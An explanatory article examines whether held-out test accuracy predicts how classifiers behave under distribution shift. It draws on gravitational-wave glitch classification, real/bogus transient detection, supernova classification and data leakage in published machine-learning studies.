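# Does held-out accuracy predict how a trained classifier behaves on inputs unlike its training data?

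## What does held-out accuracy measure, and what counts as unlike the training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. An input's label is the category that people accept as correct. Many scientific classifiers have only two labels, signal and noise. For example, a stretch of data from a gravitational-wave detector may or may not contain the trace of two merging black holes. A dip in a star's brightness may come from a planet passing in front of the star or from something else, and a new point of light in a telescope image may be a real object or a camera artefact. To build such a classifier by machine learning, researchers collect examples with known labels. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program labels most of the examples correctly.

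Held-out accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly after its developers have finished building it. High accuracy on the training examples is little evidence that a classifier can label new inputs, because a program that stored every example with its label would get all of them right and could only guess at the next input. Developers therefore divide their labelled examples into three sets before they start. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the classifier, such as a larger and a smaller network. They don't use the test set until the end, when they measure held-out accuracy.

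The validation set is kept separate from the test set because using a score to choose a model makes that score unreliable. If a developer tries twenty equally good versions and keeps the one with the best validation result, its lead is due to luck and its score is too high. Consulting a test set repeatedly causes the same problem. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that once a test result has influenced the design of the next model, the set is no longer a true test set for that model.

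### What a score of 98% supports

A held-out score is informative on the assumption that the test examples and future examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution over input-label pairs. The score is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future examples. It may be too high or too low on a given test set, but it is correct on average, according to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*.

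Suppose a classifier labels 980 of 1,000 test examples correctly. The standard exact method for the margin of error, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a 95% interval of about 96.9% to 98.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) defines this interval as the set of all true accuracies that a two-sided binomial test would not reject, given the observed score. A classifier with a true accuracy of 96.9% would get 980 or more right on only about 2.5% of test sets of this size, and one with a true accuracy of 98.8% would get 980 or fewer right equally rarely. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

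The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For a classifier with an error rate near one half, the worst case, Dive into Deep Learning calculates that a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 10,000 examples by the usual large-sample approximation and about 15,000 by a bound that holds at any sample size. When accuracy is near 98%, scores vary less, and a thousand examples give a margin of about one point.

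Scientific datasets can easily contain examples that are not independent. *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for dips in starlight. One catalogue used for labels contributed 2,557 eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. These produced 12,738 separate dip signals, about five per pair. The classifier's 37 errors on these signals came from only 15 of the pairs. A confidence interval that treats all 12,738 signals as independent is too narrow, because the effective sample size is somewhere between 2,557 and 12,738.

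Even a correctly computed confidence interval for held-out accuracy covers only future draws from the same source. A test set of a million examples would make the interval very tight, but it still wouldn't apply to data from a new telescope or a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the guarantee as narrow because it applies only to new samples from exactly the distribution that supplied the training set.

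Accuracy also counts a missed signal and a false alarm equally, though scientists rarely consider them equally serious. Three other measures distinguish the two errors. Recall is the share of true signals that the classifier finds. The false-positive rate is the share of noise examples that it calls signals. Precision is the share of its claimed signals that are true. If the 1,000 test examples contain 500 signals and 500 noise examples, and the classifier makes ten errors of each kind, then recall is 98%, the false-positive rate is 2% and precision is 98%.

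### Four kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source, by the same process, as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when either differs. The terms refer to origin rather than appearance, so a bizarre example may be ID if the source produces a few of them, and an ordinary-looking example may be OOD. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift most broadly, as any change in the joint probability of inputs and labels between the old data and the new. This definition covers several situations that have different consequences for a signal classifier.

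In covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, the Kepler space telescope observed one field of stars for a long period, while its successor TESS scans the whole sky in segments of roughly 27 days. A given planet therefore crosses its star fewer times in a TESS record, and its signal is weaker relative to the noise. The correct rule for distinguishing planets from signals that resemble them may be the same for both telescopes, but a classifier trained on Kepler data has learned that rule mostly from long, clean records and must extrapolate to short, noisy ones.

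Class proportions can also change while each class looks the same as before, which is called label shift or prior probability shift. For example, the two LIGO gravitational-wave detectors record glitches, which are short bursts of instrument noise. One kind, Slow Scattering, arises when stray light reflects off vibrating hardware. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) reports that after the detector teams changed the control of the mirror suspensions in January 2020, the rate of Slow Scattering during strong ground motion fell by a factor of about 100. The mixture of glitches was then very different from the one a classifier would have been tuned to before the change.

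Such a change can sharply reduce the precision of a search. Suppose the classifier above, with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, is applied to a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is a signal. It finds 980 of the 1,000 signals and raises 19,980 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 98%, but its precision falls from 98% to under 5%. A program that labeled every input "noise" would have an accuracy of 99.9% and find no signals.

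Concept shift is a change in the link between input and label, so that the same input calls for a different answer. It can occur when a classifier trained on Kepler data is applied to data from TESS, which has much larger pixels. Valizadegan and colleagues describe a dip in brightness whose true source lay about 5.8 arcseconds from the star under study, nearly 1.5 pixels on Kepler's camera but just over a quarter of a pixel on TESS's. Light from neighbouring stars therefore blends with the target's more often on TESS, and a dip with exactly the shape a planet would produce is more likely to come from a background source. Training on a wider range of inputs does not fix this, because the old labels are partly wrong for the new instrument. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that any remedy has to include a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

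Finally, the new data may contain classes for which the classifier has no label. In the Gravity Spy project, volunteers and a neural network sort LIGO's glitches into classes. *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy* (2024) reports that two classes identified by volunteers during LIGO's second observing run were added to the project's list, and that two more were found during the third run, from April 2019 to March 2020. The network used throughout the third run had 22 labels, none of them for the two newest classes, Fast Scattering and Low-frequency Blips. It put most of these glitches in the nearest old class or in "None of the Above". Soni and colleagues later retrained the network with the new classes included. Of the Livingston glitches that the retrained network labelled with confidence above 90%, 27.1% were Fast Scattering and 7.7% were Low-frequency Blips. When volunteers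 rather than experts chose the training set, the shares were 24.0% and 6.8%. Around a third of these glitches therefore belonged to classes that no earlier test set could have contained.

A high confidence threshold gives partial protection at best. *Utilizing aLIGO Glitch Classifications to Validate Gravitational-Wave Candidates* (2020) warns that Gravity Spy is much more likely to mislabel a glitch of an unknown kind, so it sets a minimum confidence of 0.95. But the experts picked out 400 glitches as training examples of Fast Scattering, and the old network had labeled all of them Scattered Light with confidence above 0.9.

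Real changes seldom come one at a time. Before LIGO's third run, engineers raised the laser power and made other upgrades, which changed the noise in general. The rate of stronger glitches at Livingston quadrupled, and new kinds appeared among them. An analyst also can't always tell which shift has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the data alone cannot separate a change of inputs from a change of class proportions, so the analyst also has to use knowledge of how the data arise. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A planet causes the dip in starlight, so label shift is a reasonable first guess in a planet search as long as the instrument stays the same.

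Without some assumption of this sort, there is no guarantee. The same chapter gives an extreme example in which a classifier labels pictures as cats or dogs, the pictures stay the same, and every correct label flips. Inspecting the pictures would not reveal the change, but a classifier that had 98% accuracy would drop to 2%.

### How unlike is unlike?

Engineers often grade a shift by a physical setting, such as the amount of blur or added noise, but these settings have no common unit, so a level of blur can't be equated with a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose human difficulty as the common scale. They used existing records of people sorting pictures into 16 categories under 65 distortion conditions, each one type of distortion at one strength. For each condition, they computed average human accuracy after a logit transformation,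 which stretches the ends of the scale, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation of the results for undistorted pictures. They then clustered the conditions into four groups: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD, where people did no better than chance.

The proposal makes different distortions comparable and identifies conditions so severe that a model's failure there means little. However, it does not measure distance from any model's training data. Xu and colleagues themselves found that people often outperformed models in the far group when the distortion was a blur, but other distortions in that group did not produce the same pattern. In signal searches, human vision is also sometimes a poor reference. Some binary stars produce brightness records with no visible sign that the source is not a planet, and only a spectrum of the star's light can reveal this.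 Valizadegan and colleagues found that their classifier outperformed human experts on one class of these stars when the experts had only the brightness data.

A mathematical alternative is to compare the two distributions directly. Write D for the training distribution, D′ for the new one, and acc_D(f) for the accuracy of a classifier f on D. The classical bound, as Miller and colleagues state it, is

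|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d may be the total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any one set of labelled examples. It is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions with no overlap. The bound follows almost at once, because the examples that f labels correctly form one such set, and the gap for that set cannot exceed the largest gap.

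At 98% accuracy and d = 0.1, the accuracy on the new data may lie anywhere from 88% to 100%. These two numbers alone cannot give a narrower range, since a shift of that size could move a tenth of the probability from inputs that f gets right to inputs that it gets wrong. For most actual shifts, the range is far too wide to be useful. In the calculation above, where signals went from half of the examples to one in a thousand, d was 0.499, so the bound allowed an accuracy as low as 48.1%, even though the accuracy had not changed. Estimating d also requires labelled examples from the new source, and anyone who has those can simply score the classifier on them.

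### Three meanings of "predict"

People who ask whether held-out accuracy predicts performance elsewhere may want to know different things. An astronomer planning telescope time for checking candidates needs to know the level of accuracy, such as whether a classifier that scores 98% on the test set will be right about 98% of the time on the new survey. A team choosing between two networks needs to know only whether the one with the higher test score will also do better on the new data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes competitions designed for this kind of ranking, which let developers do anything they like with the training set and rank the models by their performance on the test set.

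Held-out accuracy can be a poor estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new data and still rank classifiers correctly. If every network lost ten points on the new survey, all the test scores would be wrong as forecasts, but the ranking of the networks would be the same. Miller and colleagues report many similar cases, in which accuracy dropped substantially but the old and new scores of many models fell near one straight line.

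The third question is whether the classifier is right about a single input, such as a particular star. An average doesn't show this, even on ID data. For example, the ExoMiner++ classifier of Valizadegan and colleagues was correct on 99.7% of the signals from catalogued eclipsing binaries, but on little more than half of the signals in one category of background transit. In that category, the dip in brightness comes from another star, often within an arcsecond of the target.

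## How are training sets for signal-versus-noise classifiers built, and how do they shape what is learned?

Astronomers who repeatedly photograph the same patches of sky use real/bogus classifiers to separate genuine new objects from artefacts. Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues (2025), in *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*, report that such classifiers have exceeded 99% accuracy. They add that researchers usually spend considerable time on a new labelled set and model for each survey, and that testing a tool on unseen data cannot replace running it on the live data stream. One reason for this caution is that the training and held-out examples normally come from the same labelling procedure. An error in that procedure affects both, so the held-out score doesn't reveal it.

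### Where the labels come from

Confirmed signals are much rarer than noise. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Gravity Spy*, count at least 1.4 million glitches in the project's collection from LIGO's first three observing runs, compared with roughly a hundred gravitational-wave events over the same period. Experts could not label all of those glitches by hand, and a hundred events are very few for training a large network.

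To build the first Gravity Spy training set, experts trained a preliminary network on about 1,000 labelled glitches. The network was not very accurate. They then checked the labels it gave to further glitches, which brought the set to about 7,700 examples in 19 classes. A group of undergraduates helped build and curate the set (*Gravity Spy*, 2016). Checking a suggested label takes less time than choosing one, but a checker may accept a wrong suggestion because it is plausible. Experts also can't make distinctions that the data don't show. For example, some binary stars can be distinguished from a planet only with a spectrum.

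Volunteers extend Gravity Spy's training set. A newcomer chooses between two classes at first, and gains access to more by matching the experts' labels on images. Gravity Spy keeps a confusion matrix for each volunteer, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true class. The project combines the volunteers' answers with the network's confidence.

Bayes' rule shows how such a combination can work. Suppose the network gives a glitch a 70% chance of being a Blip and a 30% chance of being a Koi Fish, two of the project's classes. A volunteer then labels it a Blip. If that volunteer gives this label to 90% of Blips and 20% of Koi Fish, the probability of a Blip rises to 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 91%. Once the combined score passes a threshold, the glitch leaves the project with that label and can be added to the network's training set.

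The confusion matrices account for each volunteer's habitual mistakes but not for the network's. When the network is confidently wrong about an image at first, it takes more votes to overturn the label. If the volunteers don't overturn it, the network may later train on its own mistake. The team had planned to test volunteers on images that the network labelled with high confidence, but dropped the plan because some of those labels were wrong.

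The list of classes also limits the training set. Tens of thousands of glitches in the collection are marked "None of the Above". Soni and colleagues explain that volunteers who propose a new class must show that it is distinct from the others and common enough to deserve attention, so rare kinds of glitch tend not to get their own label.

Detections that astronomers have confirmed have more reliable labels, but they are an unrepresentative sample. Astronomers need a spectrum to confirm the type of a supernova (an exploding star), and they obtain one far more often for bright objects than for faint ones. In *Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility*, Townsend, Nordin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on supernovae found by this survey camera in California. Most of their examples came from a programme that tries to take a spectrum of every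 supernova that gets brighter than magnitude 18.5 (fainter objects have larger magnitudes), but the supernovae that need a classifier are mostly fainter than that.

The same team also excluded about 500 objects of rare, peculiar or doubtful type from its training set, which contained 9,533 supernovae in five classes. When the team later ran the classifier on the excluded objects, it labelled 21 of the 34 peculiar members of one class as Type Ia, the kind of supernova that cosmologists use to measure distances. A held-out set with the same exclusions could not have revealed this because it would have contained none of these objects.

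When confirmed signals are too few, developers add simulated signals, called injections, to real or simulated instrument noise. An injection's label is certain, but its shape, brightness or surroundings may be unrealistic, and a classifier can then learn to tell simulated data from real data instead of signal from noise. For the noise class, developers can label everything else that a survey's software detects as noise, because artefacts vastly outnumber real objects. The few real objects among these detections are then mislabelled, and training pushes the classifier to reject them.

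### One network, two placements of artificial stars

*Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification* (Lee, Paek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the surroundings of an injected point source matter. The Korea Microlensing Telescope Network (KMTNet) has 1.6-metre telescopes in Chile, South Africa and Australia. After gravitational-wave detectors report a merger involving a neutron star, astronomers use these telescopes to search a wide area of sky for transients, sources that appear and then fade, because one may be light from the merger.

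The search starts with image subtraction. Software aligns a new image with a reference image of the same field from an earlier date. It blurs the sharper image until stars look equally wide in both, matches their brightness and subtracts one from the other. Anything that hasn't changed should vanish, but small errors of alignment or blurring leave residues, as do saturated stars and cosmic rays. The classifier receives three small cutouts around each detection, taken from the new image, the reference image and the difference between them. *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026) describes a network used by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile that takes the same three kinds of cutout and returns a score from 0 to 1, with higher values for detections more likely to be real.

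The atmosphere and the telescope spread the point of light from a distant star or supernova into a small blot, whose shape is called the point spread function. This shape varies from night to night and across the camera, so Lee and colleagues divided each of six KMTNet images into a 4 × 4 grid and measured it in each cell. They used only stars that were neither saturated nor too faint to detect. They scaled the measured shapes to magnitudes from 16 down to the detection limit, added noise and pasted the artificial stars into the images. They then ran the usual subtraction, detection and quality filters.

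The first training set used 3,000 artificial stars scattered at random over each image. Of these 18,000 injections, 14,972 passed the filters and became the "real" examples. Random placement suits asteroids, whose positions in the sky are unrelated to those of galaxies. The second set used one artificial star at or near each of 19,203 catalogued galaxies, and 12,693 passed. This placement imitates supernovae and neutron-star mergers, which usually occur in or near a galaxy. About 85% of the injections lay within one average blot width (2.1 arcseconds) of the galaxy's centre.

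The team labelled all remaining detections that passed the filters as bogus and pooled them, so both sets had the same 59,312 bogus examples. It trained the same network, with about 1.7 million parameters, ten times on each set with different random settings. The two sets differed only in the position of the artificial stars and, modestly, in the number of real examples.

The team held back 20% of each training set for validation. Every version of the classifier did well on these held-out examples and worse on real observations. The paper plots the validation scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the exact drop is unknown. The networks trained on near-galaxy injections had high validation recall but found only 28.7% of the real objects in the test data. Their validation examples came from the same six images and followed the same placement rule as their training examples, so a network that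 relied on the rule would have scored well in validation.

The test data came from two searches. The first followed GW190814, a merger that LIGO and Virgo detected in August 2019. From 64,513 cutouts, the team matched ten cutouts to four transients that other astronomers had already identified, and 161 to known asteroids. The asteroid looked ambiguous in 97 of those 161, so an expert without the asteroid catalogue might well have labelled some of them bogus. The second search followed a later event, S230518h, and visual inspection yielded 128 real objects and 44,427 bogus detections. The table shows the average share that each version labelled correctly when a score above 0.5 counted as real. The two mixed training sets took half of their real examples from each kind of injection.

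| Test images | Number | Random | Near-galaxy | Mixed | Mixed, without the injections closest to galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transients (GW190814) | 10 | 50.0% | 85.0% | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Distinct asteroids (GW190814) | 64 | 97.3% | 44.8% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| Ambiguous asteroids (GW190814) | 97 | 63.5% | 0.6% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Real objects (S230518h) | 128 | 91.2% | 37.5% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
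| Bogus detections (S230518h) | 44,427 | 92.9% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 82.4% |

Networks trained on artificial stars injected at random positions missed half of the transient images, including those of two transients close to their host galaxies. Injecting the stars near galaxies raised the share found to 85%, but the resulting networks classified 24.4% of the bogus detections as real and rejected most of the asteroids. Lee and colleagues explain that most of the training examples labeled real included a galaxy, so the networks came to treat a galaxy as evidence of a real source, which an asteroid against empty sky lacked.

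Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the near-galaxy networks had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. This area is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen real object higher than a randomly chosen bogus one.

Many of the false alarms were variable stars. A variable star appears in both the new and the reference image, with only its brightness changed, and the team counts it as bogus because they are looking for objects absent from the reference. An artificial star placed on a small galaxy's core looks nearly the same, with a compact source in the reference image and a brighter one in the new image. The networks were therefore trained on similar images with opposite labels. When the team removed all injections within 1.15 arcseconds of a galaxy from the mixed set, false alarms fell from about 10,800 to 7,800, but the share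 of transient images found also fell, from 99% to 84%.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of real and bogus examples, as earlier work had done. They combined the 299 real images with 299 randomly drawn bogus ones, repeating the draw thirty times. Random injection had the highest accuracy at 87.5%, compared with 80.7% and 77.4% for the two mixed sets and 51.9% for near-galaxy injection. Yet it had found the smallest share of the transients, which were the purpose of the search. Its accuracy was highest because most of the identified real examples were asteroids, and a single accuracy figure weights each kind of object by how often it occurs in the test.

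The balanced test also overstates precision, which was 92% for random injection. In the full test data, which had almost 150 bogus detections for every real object, the same networks found about 246 real objects and raised about 3,140 false alarms, so their precision was roughly 7%.

The comparison on transients is weak evidence because it uses only ten images of four events. The images are not independent, and even if they were, finding five of ten would give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 19% to 81%. Training each network ten times averages out random variation between training runs but adds no test images. The results for asteroids and bogus detections come from much larger samples, and the explanation in terms of galaxies fits both.

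The S230518h data exclude every candidate that an earlier classifier scored below 0.5, because these were discarded before anyone inspected them. Real objects that the earlier classifier missed are therefore absent from the test, which may make recall look too high, and the remaining bogus detections are probably harder to classify than average. In addition, none of the six training images came from nights with exceptionally poor seeing or strong moonlight.

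### When the noise class contains signals

Nobody inspected the 59,312 training examples labeled bogus. Lee and colleagues estimate the rate of mislabeling from the S230518h data, where they looked at every cutout and found that 1,942 of 44,555, or about 4.4%, showed transients, asteroids or variable sources. The test counted only 128 of those as real, so the error rate by the study's own definition was about 0.3%. Whether a label is wrong depends partly on what the classifier is for, and an astronomer who studies variable stars would put the rate close to 4.4%.

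Rubin Observatory team members labelled thousands of detections from the observatory's first public data by hand, according to *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026). Filtering by the network's score worked well for transients but had only a limited effect for variable stars, which the training injections did not include.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, train without human labels. They accept that the noise class contains signals and adapt the training to account for them. They used images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, and placed 90% of their injections around galaxies, at distances scaled to each galaxy's size, and 10% anywhere in the image. The software detected 51,550 of the 89,570 injections, and these detections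 became the transient class. Most of the injections it missed were faint. All 43,607 ordinary detections became the bogus class.

Write y for the true class of an example, with 1 for a transient and 0 for an artefact, and ỹ for the label used in training. The errors are almost all on one side:

P(y = 0 | ỹ = 1) ≈ 0, while P(y = 1 | ỹ = 0) = η > 0.

An injection is a transient by construction, but a fraction η of the examples labelled bogus are transients. Statisticians call this class-dependent label noise.

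The team built on co-teaching, an existing method that trains two networks with different starting values side by side. For each example in a batch, each network computes a loss, which measures how far its prediction is from the label. It drops the examples with the highest losses, and the other network trains on the rest. Networks tend to learn common patterns before exceptions, so a transient mislabeled "bogus" is likely to have a high loss and be dropped. The exchange keeps each network from reinforcing its own early mistakes.

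Ordinary co-teaching drops the worst examples from the whole batch, and these can include unusual injections whose labels are correct. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore rank the two classes separately and give each its own rate of removal. For class c, the rate in training round t is

r_c(t) = r_c × min(t / T, 1),

so it rises in a straight line until round T and then stays at r_c. For the original data, they set the final rate at 5% for ordinary detections and 1% for injections. In a batch with 64 of each, the method would end up dropping three or four detections and at most one injection.

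To test the idea, they deliberately mislabelled some injections as "bogus" until these made up about 15%, 25% or 35% of the bogus class. They measured accuracy on 4,820 detections of 306 objects, which people had labelled by studying how each object's brightness changed over time. Without the added errors, ordinary training reached 91.2%, co-teaching 92.0% and the class-specific version 92.2%. With 35% errors, the figures were 81.2%, 83.1% and 87.1%. Co-teaching was slightly better than the class-specific version at the two lower error levels, with 89.9% against 88.3% at 15% and 89.4% against 89.1% at 25%. The class-specific version therefore has a clear advantage only when the labels are very bad.

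Two features of this test favoured co-teaching. The team matched the removal rates to the error rates it had introduced, whereas in a new survey the error rate η is unknown. (For the original data, the team estimated η from the disagreements between an ordinary network and its training labels.) The mislabelled examples were injections from the same simulation as the correctly labelled ones, which probably made them easier to recognise than real transients would be. Part of the decline at high error rates may be due to the smaller training set, which shrank from 95,157 examples to 30,475 as the team kept the classes balanced.

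The two training classes also differ in signal-to-noise ratio. Almost all the injections have a ratio of at least 5, and they reach higher values than the ordinary detections, so a network could use the ratio to tell the classes apart. The human-labelled data are a weak check on this because, before labelling, the team removed measurements with a ratio below 5, required good detections on at least six nights and applied further cuts, which reduced about 3.9 million objects to 342. The 92% accuracy applies to well-measured objects like these.

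The injections imitated supernovae, yet the class-specific networks found other transients and variable objects about as often as supernova-like ones (90.5% and 89.8%). This looks more encouraging than the near-galaxy result from KMTNet, but the test excluded asteroids, which the near-galaxy networks had rejected, by requiring each object to reappear at the same position on six nights. Variable stars also count as real in one study and bogus in the other.

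### Augmentation as a claim about labels

Developers can also enlarge a training set by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the examples under their original labels. This assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Where that is true, the classifier learns to ignore a difference that doesn't matter, but otherwise the developer has added mislabeled examples.

Mirroring or rotating a telescope image is safe because the sky has no preferred orientation, so a supernova image keeps its correct label. However, some artefacts run along the camera's columns, so a rotated copy may look like nothing the camera could record. Mirroring can be wrong for gravitational-wave data. The signal of two merging black holes rises in frequency as they approach each other, so mirroring a plot of frequency against time left to right produces a falling signal that the label "merger"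 no longer fits.

Resizing preserves a cutout's label only within limits. Lee and colleagues mirrored half of their KMTNet cutouts at random and resized all of them by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 before cropping out the centre. They assumed that a source up to 20% wider or narrower keeps its label, which is reasonable because the width of a star's blot varies with the weather. A much larger range would destroy evidence, because cosmic rays leave marks that differ in shape from a star's blot. The team's filters also use width, discarding detections narrower than 0.7 times or wider than 2.4 times the typical star.

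Added noise can address the gap between bright training examples and faint new ones. Townsend and colleagues began with the light curve of a supernova, its brightness measured repeatedly over weeks, and calculated how it would look from farther away. They drew a new redshift, a measure of distance, up to 0.1 above the true one, and multiplied the brightness by

D = (d_true / d_new)²,

where d is the distance that corresponds to each redshift. At twice the distance, a supernova appears a quarter as bright. They then enlarged the measurement errors according to a formula fitted to the survey's real errors, added random scatter of that size and corrected for the shift of the light towards redder colours. They kept a copy only if at least five of its measurements still stood out from the noise by a factor of five.

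For the main experiment, they ranked the supernovae of each class by peak brightness, trained on the brightest 90% and tested on the faintest 10%. They split the data before making altered copies, so no copy of a test supernova could enter the training set. Augmentation raised the share of faint Type Ia supernovae that the classifier recognised from 90% to 95%. On test light curves that the team had dimmed further with the augmentation procedure, recall rose from 86% to 96%. The result on unaltered faint supernovae is better evidence, because the dimmed ones were made using the same assumptions as the augmented training set.

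Noise may not explain all of the gain. The number of copies per class affected the results more than any other setting, and throughout, better recall for Type Ia often came with worse recall for the other types. A separate check on 320 confirmed Type Ia supernovae fainter than magnitude 18.5 gave a recall of 96%, so the gain extends beyond a single test set.

Another alteration that failed was shifting the measurement times slightly at random. Shifts of only 0.1 days (2.4 hours) reduced the precision for Type Ia, even though the events last for weeks. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the shifts moved measurements in different colours relative to one another, which blurred the small colour differences that separate Type Ia from the types most similar to it.

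The team also ran an earlier version of the classifier on live data between July and November 2024 and obtained spectra to check its answers. The classifier correctly identified 17 of 19 Type Ia supernovae, a recall of 89%, and 17 of the 21 objects it called Type Ia were of that type. With only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 67% to 99%, so the result is compatible with the 95% recall on the archive data. Both missed supernovae had a wrong redshift from a galaxy catalogue, which made them seem farther away and far more luminous than they were. The augmentation had made the training examples dimmer and noisier, but had always given them redshifts that matched the dimming.

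## When is a held-out test itself misleading?

If Townsend and colleagues had made their dimmed copies of supernovae before splitting the data, a copy of a test supernova could have ended up in the training set. The test score would then have been too high even for new supernovae from the same survey. This problem is called leakage, and it occurs when a model is trained or selected using information it will not have in use.

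Leakage is common in published science. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews of machine-learning errors from 17 fields. All 20 reported leakage, in a total of 329 papers. By mid-2024 an ongoing version of the survey listed 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026). These counts include only known cases, so they don't show what share of all papers have leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers didn't check the papers' code.

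They also re-examined papers on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed an advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, turned out to have leakage. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. None of the errors could be detected by reading the papers.

### How information leaks

The simplest leak is an example that occurs in both the training set and the test set. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, traces the collection's duplicates to repeated scanning campaigns that entered the same page more than once. The validation and test sets have almost the same rate of duplicates, which suggests that the copies were in the collection before the split. A new random split would again put copies in both the training and test sets. The remedy is to find the copies before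 splitting, then delete them or keep each set of copies on one side of the split.

Roth measured the effect of several kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets by running a clean and a leaky procedure on the same data and comparing the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The datasets are all tables with two classes, and half have fewer than about 1,900 rows, so the results may not apply to images or detector data. When duplicates made up 10% of the data, the standardised effect was three times as large for decision trees, which can memorise single rows, as for naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each class. Duplicates can therefore also change which model looks best.

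Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set into the training set. Developers often rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the leak occurs if they calculate the feature's original mean and standard deviation from all the data. Mistakes of this type, which textbooks warn against, never raised the AUC by as much as 0.005 in Roth's experiments, and one chain of preprocessing steps lowered it by 0.007. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites earlier work by Moscovich and Rosset, who also found that the bias can go in either direction.

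Other preprocessing steps can leak more information from the test set. Choosing features by how well they predict the label across the whole dataset raised the AUC by 0.018 on average in 49 datasets with many features for their number of rows. In one paper on civil war, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Developers can avoid all of these leaks by splitting the data first, fitting each preprocessing step on the training set alone and applying it unchanged to the test set.

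A feature can also reveal the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In a planet search, a catalogue column that astronomers fill in only after following up a promising candidate would have the same effect. The remedy is to check whether each feature will be known when the model makes its prediction.

Software can find some of these faults. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a tool that flags overlapping data, misplaced preprocessing and repeated use of a test set in programmers' notebooks, and *bioLeak* (2026) describes one that builds safer splits and looks for duplicates in biomedical data. However, judging whether a drug record will exist when a doctor needs the prediction requires knowledge of medical practice. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a "model info sheet", on which researchers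 argue why their result is free of each kind of leakage.

### Random and grouped splits

Examples from the same source can leak information between the training and test sets even if none are copies. In one study of tissue images that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, the two sets contained different images of the same patients, although the study made a claim about new patients. The TESS data contain about five dip signals for each eclipsing binary, so a random split would cause the same problem. A grouped split prevents it by putting all examples from one source in either the training set or the test set.

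Mitra (2026), in *The Generalization Gap in Machine Learning EoS Inference*, measured how much this choice can matter, using simulated gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae, in which the core of a massive star collapses and rebounds. These waves may carry information about the equation of state of nuclear matter, which relates its pressure to its density, temperature and composition. The catalogue contained 1,764 usable signals, computed for 21 equations of state and many patterns of rotation.

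The task was regression, which means predicting numbers instead of categories. The model had to estimate three constants: the incompressibility of nuclear matter, the energy cost of an excess of neutrons (the symmetry energy), and how fast that cost changes with density. Mitra scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

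Mitra first used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data at random into five parts and testing a model on each part after training it on the other four. Mitra then held out one whole equation of state at a time and trained on the other 20. The table shows the results for the main model, an ensemble of decision trees. Errors are mean absolute errors in MeV, a unit of energy.

| Constant | R², random split | R², whole equation of state held out | Error, whole equation of state held out | Error of guessing the catalogue mean |
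|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressibility | 0.70 | −1.06 | 44.57 | 31.19 |
| Symmetry energy | 0.67 | −0.65 | 3.19 | 2.47 |
| Slope of the symmetry energy | 0.60 | −0.82 | 30.54 | 23.35 |

On an unfamiliar equation of state, the model did worse than a constant guess, as did linear models, random forests and neural networks. Under the random split, nearly every test signal had close matches in the training set, with the same equation of state and a slightly different rotation, so a model could do well by recognising which group of signals it belonged to.

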